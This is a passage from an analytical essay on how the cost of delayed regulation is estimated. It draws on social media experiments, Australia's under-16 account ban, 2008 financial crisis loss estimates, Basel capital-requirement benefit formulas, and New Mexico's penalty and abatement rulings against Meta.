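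Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have not settled whether social media harms well-being. One from 2022 combined 226 studies of the correlation between social media use and well-being. Pooling more correlations is unlikely to help, because when Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions. *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ferguson concluded that the experiments did not support claims of harm. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed abstentions of a day or so, when withdrawal can make people feel worse, with abstentions of several weeks.

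Ferguson's average is larger than the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, but only their sample was large enough to distinguish such an effect from zero. The disagreement about adults is therefore partly about whether an effect of that size deserves concern. The evidence for children is much thinner, because neither of the large experiments included anyone under 18. Some harm to young women seems likely, but extending that to thirteen-year-olds is a guess. The effect on them could be several times larger or close to zero.

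The best kind of rule is also uncertain. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access to platforms.

### The first results from Australia

Australia now provides evidence on the effects of an actual rule. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Neither children who keep an account nor their parents face a penalty. The companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. But these figures count accounts, and one child can have several.

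Surveys of children show a much smaller change. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, is evaluating the law with researchers from Stanford University. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports survey answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15, collected just before the law took effect and again about three months after.

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
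|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| on YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| on Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| on TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| on Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The share of children with an account fell by a fifth, but the share using any restricted platform fell by only a twentieth. Many children can watch videos without logging in or borrow someone else's account. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Another 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.

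A separate study in the British Medical Journal had similar results. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. The difference may be an early effect of the law, but it could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

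Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in well-being, and 65% thought the law had not affected them. These answers are weak evidence about whether social media harms children, since most of them kept using it. eSafety says it is too early to judge the policy, because the conditions for it to work do not yet exist.

Some attitudes relevant to the collective trap changed. The share of children who agreed that those without social media are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allow. If these shifts continue, staying off the platforms could become easier for each child. There were also signs that children were switching to other online activities and hiding their social media use. They used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social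 media rose from 23% to 33%.

Enforcement may still improve. In March 2026 eSafety said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, and the government plans to double it (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026).

### From a measured effect to a national cost

Converting these results into a cost of delay takes a series of steps, most of which rest on assumptions. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical population of one million adolescents.

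| Step | Value used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extra depression caused by social media | 2 cases per 100 people | Measured among college students from 2004 to 2006, with the objections above |
| Same effect on adolescents and current platforms | no change | Assumed |
| Quality of life lost in each case | one-fifth of a healthy year, every year | Assumed |
| Value of a healthy year | $517,324 | The CDC's opioid estimate for 2017 |
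| Reduction achieved by a real rule | 5% (use) or 20% (accounts) | Measured in Australia after three months |
| Harm falls in proportion to that reduction | yes | Assumed |
| Length of the delay | five years | Assumed |

The first four rows add up to a burden of about $2.1 billion a year. A rule that worked as well as Australia's did in its first three months would prevent $0.1 billion to $0.4 billion of that each year, so a five-year delay would cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion before discounting. Multiplying the total burden by five would give more than $10 billion, but that assumes the rule would prevent all of the harm.

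These estimates do not yet subtract the value of access to the children who lose it. The total burden is about $2,070 per adolescent a year. If the true effect is half as large, which is roughly the ratio of the Instagram experiment to the campus study, and a case of depression is equivalent to losing a tenth of a healthy year instead of a fifth, the harm is about $520 a year. TikTok users in the collective-trap study wanted the equivalent of $715 a year to leave the platform alone, so on these numbers delaying the rule would have been a net benefit. But if the rule removes everyone at once, the same users would pay $312 a year to have it, and the cost of delay is positive. Adding the $312 to the $520 would overstate the total, since students who dislike what TikTok does to their mood have probably allowed for it in their price.

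People may also respond differently when everyone cuts back on social media than when one person does. In a challenge run by Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, peers cut their TikTok and Instagram use together and moved to other social apps more than people had in earlier experiments where individuals left alone. A national rule could therefore do more good than individual experiments suggest, by ending the fear of missing out, or less, by moving whole groups of friends to an app that the rule does not cover.

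The published national figures do not meet this test. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over the past two decades, using assumptions they describe as relatively strong. Their estimate compares the actual increase with a world without Facebook, so it gives a share of the total burden but does not specify an alternative rule, a start date or a money value. The 2018 experiment does give a money value, $31 billion, but this measures the benefits to users who expect their friends to stay and does not separate out harm to their health. Nobody appears to have published a national cost of delay for social media that gives evidence for every step.

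Australia may eventually supply some of the missing evidence. eSafety is following more than 4,000 families until late 2027, and its sample includes 16-year-olds, who can serve as a rough comparison group. However, the law took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it.

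## Whole-economy comparisons: derivatives and the 2008 financial crisis

A financial crisis, like Australia's nationwide law, leaves researchers without a comparison group. The 2008 crisis hit every American state and most other rich economies, so economists have compared the United States with a projection of its earlier growth. This gives an estimate of the cost of the whole crisis. Estimating the cost of the decision to leave derivatives unregulated would also require working out how much of the crisis derivatives caused, and experts disagree widely about that.

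### How a private contract spread losses

Traders call privately arranged derivatives *over-the-counter*. Many of these contracts are *swaps*, in which the parties exchange payments over a set period. A company with a variable-rate loan, for example, can swap its changing payments for fixed ones. In a *credit default swap*, the buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if a particular loan or bond defaults. This is close to insurance, except that the buyer doesn't have to own the loan or bond, so any number of people can bet on the same one.

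The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold such protection on about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, and no regulator made it set aside capital to cover the promise. Suppose, for example, that a bank paid AIG $100,000 a year to protect $100 million of securities. If their market price fell by 30%, the contract could oblige AIG to hand over $30 million as collateral, equal to 300 years of fees, long before anyone knew how many homeowners would default.

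In September 2008 AIG could not raise the cash it needed. If it had failed, the banks that had bought protection from it would have borne the losses while their other mortgage holdings were also collapsing in value. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to prevent this.

Derivatives also spread losses between firms that had not failed. *Macroeconomic impact assessment of OTC derivatives regulatory reforms* (Macroeconomic Assessment Group on Derivatives, 2013) describes how this happens. When a large dealer looks more likely to fail, the firms it owes money to mark down their contracts with it. This weakens those firms, so their own trading partners mark down their contracts with them. In 2008, outsiders could not see who owed what to whom, and they became reluctant to lend to anyone who might be exposed.

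### Measuring the crisis against a trend

The *trend method* has three steps. Economists project the output the country would have produced without the crisis, subtract what it actually produced (or what they expect it to produce), and add up the gaps:

Loss = Σ (T(t) − Y(t)) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here T(t) is trend output in year *t*, Y(t) is actual or forecast output, and r is the discount rate. The trend is the counterfactual, and the estimate depends heavily on how economists draw it.

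In *How Bad Was It?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas staff paper, Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum (2013) projected output without the crisis in three ways. They also considered whether the record oil prices of 2008 would have caused a mild recession anyway, in which case only the loss beyond that recession is due to the crisis. The table gives the loss as a share of 2007 output and in 2012 dollars.

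| Assumed trend after 2007 | No other cause of recession | Oil prices cause a mild recession anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person grows by 2.1% a year | 90% ($13.7 trillion) | 77% ($11.7 trillion) |
| Output per working-age adult grows by 2% a year | 72% ($10.9 trillion) | 59% ($9.0 trillion) |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate of the economy's potential, with the recession's effect removed | 51% ($7.7 trillion) | 39% ($6.0 trillion) |

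The headline range of $6 trillion to $14 trillion comes from the opposite corners of this table. Switching from output per person to output per working-age adult accounts for just over a third of the difference, switching from output per working-age adult to the CBO's estimate for about two-fifths, and the oil shock for the rest. The first switch matters because the population is ageing. The Census Bureau expected the population to grow by 0.8% a year until 2023 but the working-age population by only 0.4%. The trend based on output per person does not account for the growing share of retired people, and by 2023 it is 12% above the CBO's path, compared with 5% for the trend based on output per working-age adult.

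The discount rate matters less here than it did for lead, because most of the losses come within a few years. Atkinson and colleagues used 3.5%. Without discounting, the range would be 47% to 112% of a year's output, and at 7% it would be 33% to 74%.

Another choice is where the trend begins. If an unsustainable boom had pushed output too high by 2007, the trend should start lower and the loss would be smaller. Atkinson and colleagues started from actual output because they thought the excess was in Americans' spending, much of it on imports, rather than in what the country produced. They were less sure how to treat the oil shock. Investors fleeing property may have helped drive up commodity prices, in which case the shock was partly a result of the crisis and the left-hand column is the appropriate one.

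### Temporary or permanent loss

The estimated cost of a crisis depends most on whether output is assumed to return to trend. If a crisis lowers output by 7% and the gap closes in equal steps over ten years, the present value of the loss at a 5% discount rate is about a third of one year's output, compared with 140% if output stays 7% lower permanently.

Atkinson and colleagues assumed a full recovery by about 2021, which on the highest trend required growth of more than 4% a year for most of the period. They called this a middle course between an immediate rebound and a permanent loss. When they used professional forecasters' more pessimistic projections, still counting losses only up to 2023, they estimated losses of 65% to 165% of a year's output, or $9.9 trillion to $25.2 trillion.

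The recovery they assumed did not come. Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein (2018), in *The Financial Crisis at 10*, reported that output in 2017 was about 12 percentage points below the path the CBO projected in 2007. The CBO itself attributed much of this shortfall to trends that began before the recession. To separate the crisis from those trends, Barnichon and colleagues built a statistical model of how credit conditions affect output, using data from 1973 to 2006. They measured credit conditions by the extra interest that companies pay over the government's rate, after allowing for their default risk. Then they ran the model without the financial shocks of 2007 and 2008.

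In that simulation the United States has a mild recession, with output falling by 1.5%, and output ends 2017 only 5 points below the old path. The crisis accounts for the other 7 points of the actual shortfall. Output averages about $50,000 per person, so a 7% loss is $3,500 a year. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent loss of that size has a present value of $70,000 for every American, or 140% of one year's output per person.

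This is better than treating the whole gap as a cost of the crisis, which would have overstated the loss by about 70%. But the model was fitted to mostly mild disruptions, so its estimate for a severe one is an extrapolation. The assumption that the loss is permanent is also hard to defend in detail, because the longer output stays low, the more likely it is that something other than the crisis is responsible.

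In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, surveyed the research on the crisis in *Financial Regulatory Reform* and gave a range of losses from several trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. A Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate of $5.7 trillion by 2018 is near the bottom of the range. The CBO measured how far output fell below the economy's potential. It believed the crisis had also lowered that potential, so its figure leaves out part of the damage. The top of the range is based on research that found earlier crises cost more than a full year's output. GAO noted that if the latest one did too, the loss could exceed $13 trillion. The campaign group Better Markets dropped the condition in the headline of its press release, *GAO Reports that the Losses from the Financial Crisis* (2013).

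Better Markets had earlier published an estimate of $12.8 trillion, which included output that the country would have lost without government intervention. Atkinson and colleagues objected that nobody bore that loss. The avoided loss would belong in an estimate of what the rescue achieved.

The loss can also be measured by consumption instead of output. Atkinson and colleagues calculate that Americans' consumption was 8.4% below its old trend, about $5,000 a year for each working-age adult. If households cut back because they expected lower incomes for life, the loss comes to between 100% and 190% of a year's output. But some of the earlier spending came from borrowing against inflated house prices and could not have lasted. The consumption estimate cannot be added to the output estimate, because households consume out of the income that output generates.

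### The dispute over how much derivatives contributed

All of these estimates compare the actual economy with one that had no crisis. They are total burdens, like the yearly totals for opioids, and none is tied to a rule that would have prevented the loss. People still use them to defend particular rules. ThinkAdvisor (2013) reported that Tim Johnson, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called GAO's estimate a "truly staggering sum" and a reminder to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act in full. The same GAO report described the act's benefits as difficult to quantify.

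The strongest official case against derivatives comes from the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that Congress created to explain the crisis. It called the 2000 law that exempted most private derivatives "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The majority argued that credit default swaps reassured investors in risky mortgage securities, which kept money flowing into bad loans. The swaps also made possible *synthetic* securities, which are bets on mortgage securities that someone else owns, so one bad loan could cause losses several times over. When house prices fell, it said, AIG's swap obligations and the unseen contracts between large firms turned losses into panic. Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, agreed that derivatives had played "a central role", though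 he chaired the agency that was about to gain power over them.

Yet the majority also concluded that regulators could have stopped the crisis with powers they already had. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have made investment banks hold more capital. If so, the crisis was avoidable without any new law on derivatives.

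Four of the commission's ten members dissented. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, listed ten essential causes, starting with a worldwide glut of cheap credit. They blamed the people and firms that misused financial instruments rather than the instruments, and they dismissed derivatives unrelated to credit as irrelevant. Their best argument is that a feature unique to American law cannot fully explain the crisis, because Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and large banks failed in several European countries, some with stricter regulation than the United States.

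The comparison is weaker evidence about credit default swaps, however. Some of the troubled European banks had bought American mortgage risk, so American rules could have affected them. The three dissenters also accepted that synthetic securities had amplified bets on housing, and that governments rescued some firms because their contracts tied them to so many others. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, attributed the crisis to government housing policy.

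In a 2011 article, the law professor Lynn Stout argued that the crisis was the foreseeable result of the 2000 law. She wrote that under an old common-law rule, courts would not enforce a private bet on prices unless one of the parties was hedging a real risk. Speculators therefore had to use exchanges, which had their own safeguards. The 2000 law removed that rule. An advantage of her argument is that it has a specific counterfactual, the law as it stood before the change.

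It is less clear what that law would have prevented. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had already exempted non-standardised swaps between two parties in 1993. Doubts remained about the many swaps that had since become standardised. AIG's contracts protected particular mortgage securities, so some of them might have qualified for the older exemption. Many of AIG's customers also owned those securities and were hedging, which the old rule allowed.

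The financial economist René Stulz concluded in 2010 that credit default swaps did not cause the dramatic events of the crisis, and that the private market in them worked well during much of the crisis's first year. He thought that moving all trading to exchanges would have costs as well as benefits, and that banning the private market could leave society worse off. He also acknowledged that economists had barely begun to measure the gains and losses.

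Unregulated swaps probably made the crisis worse, mainly through AIG. The claim that regulating swaps would have prevented the crisis is much weaker, because Merrill Lynch and other firms lost billions on mortgage securities they held directly.

Even if everyone agreed on the history, there might be no single percentage of the crisis's cost attributable to unregulated derivatives. Suppose the crisis cost $10 trillion and could not have happened without both reckless mortgage lending and unregulated swaps. A good rule for either would have saved the whole $10 trillion, so the two shares add up to 200%. If the crisis would have happened anyway and swaps raised its cost by a quarter, from $8 trillion to $10 trillion, regulating them would have saved $2 trillion. The same problem arises in dividing responsibility for lung cancer between smoking and asbestos among workers exposed to both. The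 amount a particular rule would have saved is well defined, given everything else that regulators did and failed to do.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that saving for 1998 or 2000. The closest substitute is a forward-looking estimate from 2012 that relies on a formula banking regulators had used for a different rule.

### Multiplying a probability by a loss

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main economies, wanted to know in 2010 whether banks should hold more capital. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. The Committee could not tell which future crises a stricter rule would prevent, so it calculated an average. The formula in the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) is:

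yearly benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L

where p₀ is the yearly probability of a crisis without the rule, p₁ the probability with it, and L the cost of a crisis as a share of one year's output. Subtracting the rule's yearly cost gives the net benefit. This is the cost of one year's delay, with expected harm in place of observed harm, and economists have since used the same approach for advanced AI.

The Committee estimated the starting probability by counting crises in its member countries since 1985. One list had 34 and another 24, which gives a probability of 3.6% to 5.2% a year, or about one crisis per country every 20 to 25 years. For L it took the median of published estimates, which again depended on whether the loss was treated as permanent. The median was 19% of a year's output in studies that treated the loss as temporary, 158% in those that allowed for permanent damage, and 63% across all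 comparable studies.

The hardest part was estimating how much extra capital reduces the probability of a crisis. The Committee averaged the results of six models. Some relied on the historical link between banks' capital and later crises, and others simulated a group of banks and counted how often several failed together. With capital at 7% of risk-weighted assets, the average probability was 4.6% a year, close to the historical rate. At 8% it was 3.0%. The Committee estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would make loans slightly more expensive and lower output by 0.09%.

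The table applies these numbers to three possible increases. Its last three columns show the yearly net benefit, as a percentage of output, for each of the three estimates of what a crisis costs.

| Increase in capital ratio | Yearly probability of a crisis | Crisis costs 19% | Crisis costs 63% | Crisis costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 4.6% to 3.0% | +0.21 | +0.92 | +2.44 |
| 10% to 11% | 1.4% to 1.0% | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.54 |
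| 14% to 15% | 0.4% to 0.3% | −0.07 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

In the middle column of the first row, for example, the probability falls by 1.6 points. 1.6% of 63 is 1.01, and subtracting 0.09 leaves 0.92. The first extra point of capital is worthwhile on all three estimates. At 10%, whether more capital is worthwhile depends on whether crises do lasting damage. At 14%, it is worthwhile only on the largest estimate, which the Committee trusted least.

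The same numbers can be used to estimate the cost of delay. Raising capital from 7% to 10% has a net benefit of about 1.75% of output a year if a crisis costs 63%, and 0.34% if it costs 19%. For an economy the size of the United States in 2007, a five-year delay would therefore cost roughly $1.3 trillion or $0.26 trillion. These figures are averages over many possible histories. On the Committee's probabilities, the chance of at least one crisis in the five years is about 21% without the extra capital and 7% with it. Most five-year delays would therefore cost nothing and save banks and borrowers some money, while a few would end in a disaster like the one described by estimates made after 2008.

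The Committee listed reasons why its results could be wrong in either direction. It may have understated the benefits by assuming that more capital would make crises rarer but not milder, and it overstated the cost by assuming that banks would pass all of it on to borrowers. It may also have overstated the benefits, because lending might move to firms that the rule doesn't cover, banks might take bigger hidden risks, and the past link between capital and crises might not hold once regulators rely on it.

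### The nearest estimate for derivatives

Three years later the Macroeconomic Assessment Group on Derivatives applied the formula to the new rules for private derivatives. These require traders to settle standard contracts through a central clearing house, post more collateral, and hold more capital. The Group could not observe what banks owed each other, so it built a network of 41 banks from their published totals. It raised the default risk of the 16 largest dealers and traced the losses through the network until they stopped spreading. It counted a crisis if at least two banks ended up with assets of more than 40 times their capital.

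Without the rules, the Group estimated that shocks large enough to cause this had a probability of 0.26% a year. With them, the probability was close to zero, provided that no clearing house failed. It took the cost of a crisis from the Basel Committee's work, rounded to 60%:

0.26% × 60% = 0.16% of output a year

The rules would lower output by 0.04%, leaving a net benefit of 0.12%. The gross benefit ranged from 0.09% to 0.33% under other assumptions about the network, the banks' sensitivity to losses and how many failures make a crisis.

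If this net benefit had applied throughout the 2000s, waiting ten years to regulate would have had an expected cost of about 1.2% of a year's output, or about $180 billion. But the Group modelled the market at the end of 2012, when traders already settled about 40% of contracts by value through clearing houses. The earlier market may have been far more dangerous. A risk of 0.26% a year implies an average of one such crisis in nearly 400 years, and a 2% chance of one in the eight years after the 2000 law. If derivatives were central to the 2008 crisis, as the Commission's majority believed, there is reason to think 0.26% is too low for that period.

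Dividing 0.26% by the average crisis risk of 4.5% gives about 6%, which describes how often derivatives might set off a crisis. It doesn't measure how much damage they did in 2008, so it can't be used to attribute 6% of that crisis's losses to them. The Group found little earlier research on how derivatives affect the economy.

### Can anyone cost a financial rule?

The legal scholar John Coates argued in a 2015 article that numbers like these are guesses with a scientific appearance. He worked through six financial rules, including higher capital requirements for banks and the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. He concluded that the effects of none of the six could be estimated precisely and reliably, because causal evidence is weak, the data are poor, and the results depend on disputed models of the whole economy. People also adapt to financial rules,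 which makes past data a poor basis for prediction. Coates objected to courts striking down rules because an agency had failed to quantify costs and benefits. He thought this would encourage agencies to hide their judgements behind figures. He did not object to listing and weighing costs and benefits.

Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, took the opposite view. They argued that regulators in other fields routinely put numbers on uncertain harms, and that finance has unusually good data and already deals in money. An agency that declines to quantify still has to decide how strict a rule should be, and without figures it is harder to check that decision or notice industry influence on it. They suggested that agencies could adopt a standard value for the cost of a crisis, much as they use a standard value of a statistical life.

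Coates is right that the fall in probability is the weakest number. A standard value for L would make estimates comparable but would not improve that number. Some decisions, however, don't require an accurate estimate of it. When a crisis costs 19% of a year's output, an extra point of capital that lowers output by 0.09% is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly probability of a crisis by at least about half a percentage point. The models estimated a fall of 1.6 points for the step from 7% to 8%, so the estimate could be three times too high without changing the conclusion. For the derivatives rules, a fall of 0.07 points would have been enough, and the Group estimated 0.26. For the step from 10% to 11%, the estimated fall of 0.4 points is slightly below what the lowest crisis cost requires, so the figures don't show whether the step is worthwhile.

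## Numbers produced by lawsuits

A court that finds a company liable usually has to put a dollar figure on the harm, while regulators can argue for years about whether to do so. As a result, when governments act late, lawsuits often produce the first official figures. One lawsuit over the effects of Instagram and Facebook on children in New Mexico produced estimates from $27 million to $3.7 billion for repairing the same harm.

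Companies make four kinds of payment in such cases. *Damages* compensate a plaintiff for losses already suffered, and a jury may add punitive damages as punishment. *Public Schools and Social Media Addiction* (Calvert, 2026) describes a Los Angeles jury that awarded $6 million in compensatory and punitive damages to a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., who had sued Meta and Google. *Civil penalties* punish a company for breaking a law, usually up to a fixed maximum per violation. An *abatement fund* pays for programmes to end or reduce a continuing harm, and its size is the *abatement cost*. A *settlement* is the amount both sides accept to end the litigation. Only compensatory damages are meant to measure harm, and they cover only the people who sued.

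### Penalties count violations

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first phase of the trial, in early 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misrepresenting the risks to young users. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the legal maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

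The state had asked for more than $2 billion, which Fortune (2026) reported was $5,000 for each of two types of violation, multiplied by an estimated 208,700 monthly users under 18. The jury's figure is closer to a measure of harm, because it requires a judgement about what young people would have done with better information. But it still adds $5,000 for each teenager counted, whether that teenager became suicidal or lost nothing.

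A second New Mexico case against Meta, about privacy, shows how much a penalty can differ from the harm done. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that jurors found about 43.9 million violations, enough for a maximum penalty of $219.5 billion. The judge cut this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The count was so high because jurors accepted that Facebook's statements had deceived the state's whole population of about 2.1 million, including people who did not use it (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Meta's lawyers objected that the state had not shown that the statements harmed anyone. The privacy penalty is 67 times the one for misleading children, under the same law and the same maximum of $5,000 per violation.

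### Three prices for one repair

In the second phase, held without a jury in May 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. New Mexico's nuisance statute provides for abatement but not damages, so the dispute was about the cost of repair.

Dana Weiner, a child welfare expert, designed the state's plan, and the economist Kelly O'Donnell estimated its cost at $3.7 billion over 15 years (KANW, *New Mexico Department of Justice rests case in second phase*, 2026). More than $2.8 billion of that was to treat mental health problems among 11- to 17-year-olds, and the rest was for measures including publicity campaigns, screening and referrals. Novak Jones reported for Reuters that Meta's lawyer exposed a weakness: the plan would pay for the care of all the state's teenagers,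 whatever had caused their problems. O'Donnell said she had not tried to estimate how much of the cost was unrelated to social media.

By June the state was asking for much less. Its final request was $953 million, which it called Meta's "equitable share" of the larger plan (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG seeks nearly $1 billion payment from Meta*). Meta would get back any money left after 15 years.

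Meta's economic expert testified that $27 million would be enough for abatement and called the state's proposal "a spending plan" (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Expert Says $27M Is Better Number For Abatement*). That is less than the $33 million the judge later set aside for awareness and prevention alone. The low figure fits Meta's view of abatement. Its lawyers compared the state's request to making a factory that had polluted a lake pay for every cancer patient's treatment for the next 15 years, when in their view the proper remedy was to stop the pollution.

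Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. He started from the state's cost estimate and cut the period to five years, reasoning that a 15-year plan would treat harms that do not yet exist. He refused to fund new clinics or hospitals. He also reduced the amount to account for harm caused by other social media companies, but he never stated the percentage, so nobody can reproduce his total.

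The award is 60% of the state's final request but covers a third of the time. It averages about $113 million a year, compared with $64 million a year for the state's request if spread evenly. Unless the state planned to spend most of the money early, Meta must pay more per year than the state requested.

### Dividing the harm among causes and companies

The main evidence on how much harm social media caused came from Zachary Ward, a health scientist at Harvard. He used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils to estimate *attributable fractions*, the shares of cases that would not have occurred without social media. After adjusting for other risk factors in the survey, he attributed to social media 26% of cases of depressive symptoms, 20% of anxiety symptoms, and 40% of disordered eating among middle-school pupils. He also estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health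 concern would have had none without social media. By his estimate, these children were one in ten of all those aged 11 to 17, which implies that about half had some concern, so the definition was broad.

An attributable fraction is only as reliable as the causal estimate behind it. Justin McCrary, an economist and law professor who testified for Meta, said that Ward's findings were correlational (Dinzeo and Swift 2026, *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation*). The judge found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete and accepted Ward's analysis. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges suggests more caution. It found that depression rose from 25% to 27% of students, so Facebook accounted for about 7% of cases, roughly a quarter of Ward's figure for depressive symptoms. The platforms and ages differ, so both results could be right, but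 a survey taken at one time cannot easily separate the effect of social media on teenagers' unhappiness from the tendency of unhappy teenagers to use it more.

Ward's estimates also cover all social media. The court cited survey results in which 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily and 20% used Facebook, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok. By that crude measure, Meta accounts for 35% of daily use among these four platforms, and including Snapchat would lower its share. The table adjusts the state's plan in turn for the period, Ward's 21% and this 35%.

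| Step | Multiply by | Cost left |
|---|---|---|
| The state's plan over 15 years, for illness from any cause | – | $3.7 billion |
| Only the first five years | 1/3 | $1.23 billion |
| Only illness due to social media | 0.21 | $259 million |
| Only Meta's share of daily use | 0.35 | $91 million |

These three choices account for a fortyfold difference. The remaining gap, from $91 million to $27 million, probably comes from Meta's narrower idea of abatement. The calculation is rough because it assumes even spending and shrinks every part of the plan in proportion. A screening programme still has to reach all the children it identifies, even if only 21% of them are ill due to social media, so its cost wouldn't fall by 79%.

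The judge's figure is six times the last line of the table, partly because the law does not divide harm in this way. He drew on a California lead paint case, which held that a company whose promotions were a substantial factor in a nuisance could be liable even though others had contributed. He also reasoned that a company must take its victims as it finds them, so the other hardships of New Mexico's children did not excuse Meta. He wrote that Meta should not have to remedy harms unconnected to its platforms, but none of the reductions he listed was for illness with other causes.

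### Why abatement cost is a poor measure of harm

Even if everyone agreed on the shares, the cost of repair could differ greatly from the size of the harm. An abatement fund pays for future work, so it omits suffering and what families and schools lost before the judgment. It also omits deaths, because no programme can reverse them, yet deaths account for most of the cost of opioids in most estimates. The fund can also cost more than the harm it removes if the programmes are expensive and work badly.

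The $567 million also does not measure how much harm better rules would have prevented if they had covered the whole industry from an earlier date. Biedscheid ordered some rules, but only for Meta. The company must stop sending push notifications to minors at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts on their accounts by default, and limit minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. At the end of the trial, he had said, "I am not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one," States Newsroom reported. He refused to order changes to endless scrolling or to the recommendation algorithms, partly because of legal protections for online content and partly because restrictions on Meta alone could damage it unfairly. He also expected that strict age checks on one company would send children to its rivals.

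Opioid cases raised the same problem earlier. In 2019 Oklahoma asked a judge to order Johnson & Johnson to pay about $17 billion for a 30-year abatement plan. The judge decided that the state had proved the cost of only the first year and ordered $572 million. He later cut this to $465 million because he had priced one item at $107.6 million instead of $107,600. Oklahoma's supreme court overturned the whole award in 2021, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not extend to selling prescription opioids. None of these changes reflected a change in the size of the epidemic. Courts elsewhere have read nuisance law differently. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that West Virginia's law lets a court make opioid distributors pay for efforts to repair the harm, and the New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on that ruling.

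### Settlements and school districts

In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle child-safety claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas separately announced a deal worth over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Under the main agreement, which needs court approval, Meta would pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. The final sum depends on whether companies such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Nearly $5 billion therefore depends on competitors' future decisions, which cannot change how much harm Meta has already done.

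Minnesota will receive $214 million to $307 million from its settlement with Meta, or about $37 to $53 per resident. New Mexico won $942 million at trial in its child-safety case against the company, or about $450 per resident. Nothing suggests that Meta harmed New Mexicans ten times as much. New Mexico risked losing at trial and still faces Meta's promised appeal, while Minnesota accepted a smaller, more certain sum. Orlando Weekly reported that Florida's attorney general rejected the deal and called the payouts "peanuts" compared with the harm.

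Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a sum that legal experts thought unlikely if not impossible, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A company has reason to quote an enormous figure when it wants a court to see the law as unreasonable. Meta settled for $17 billion, about 1% of the figure it quoted. Similarly, three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed in 2021 to pay up to $26 billion over opioids, about 1% of the White House's estimate of the epidemic's cost in 2023 alone. Neither percentage measures the share of the harm the companies caused.

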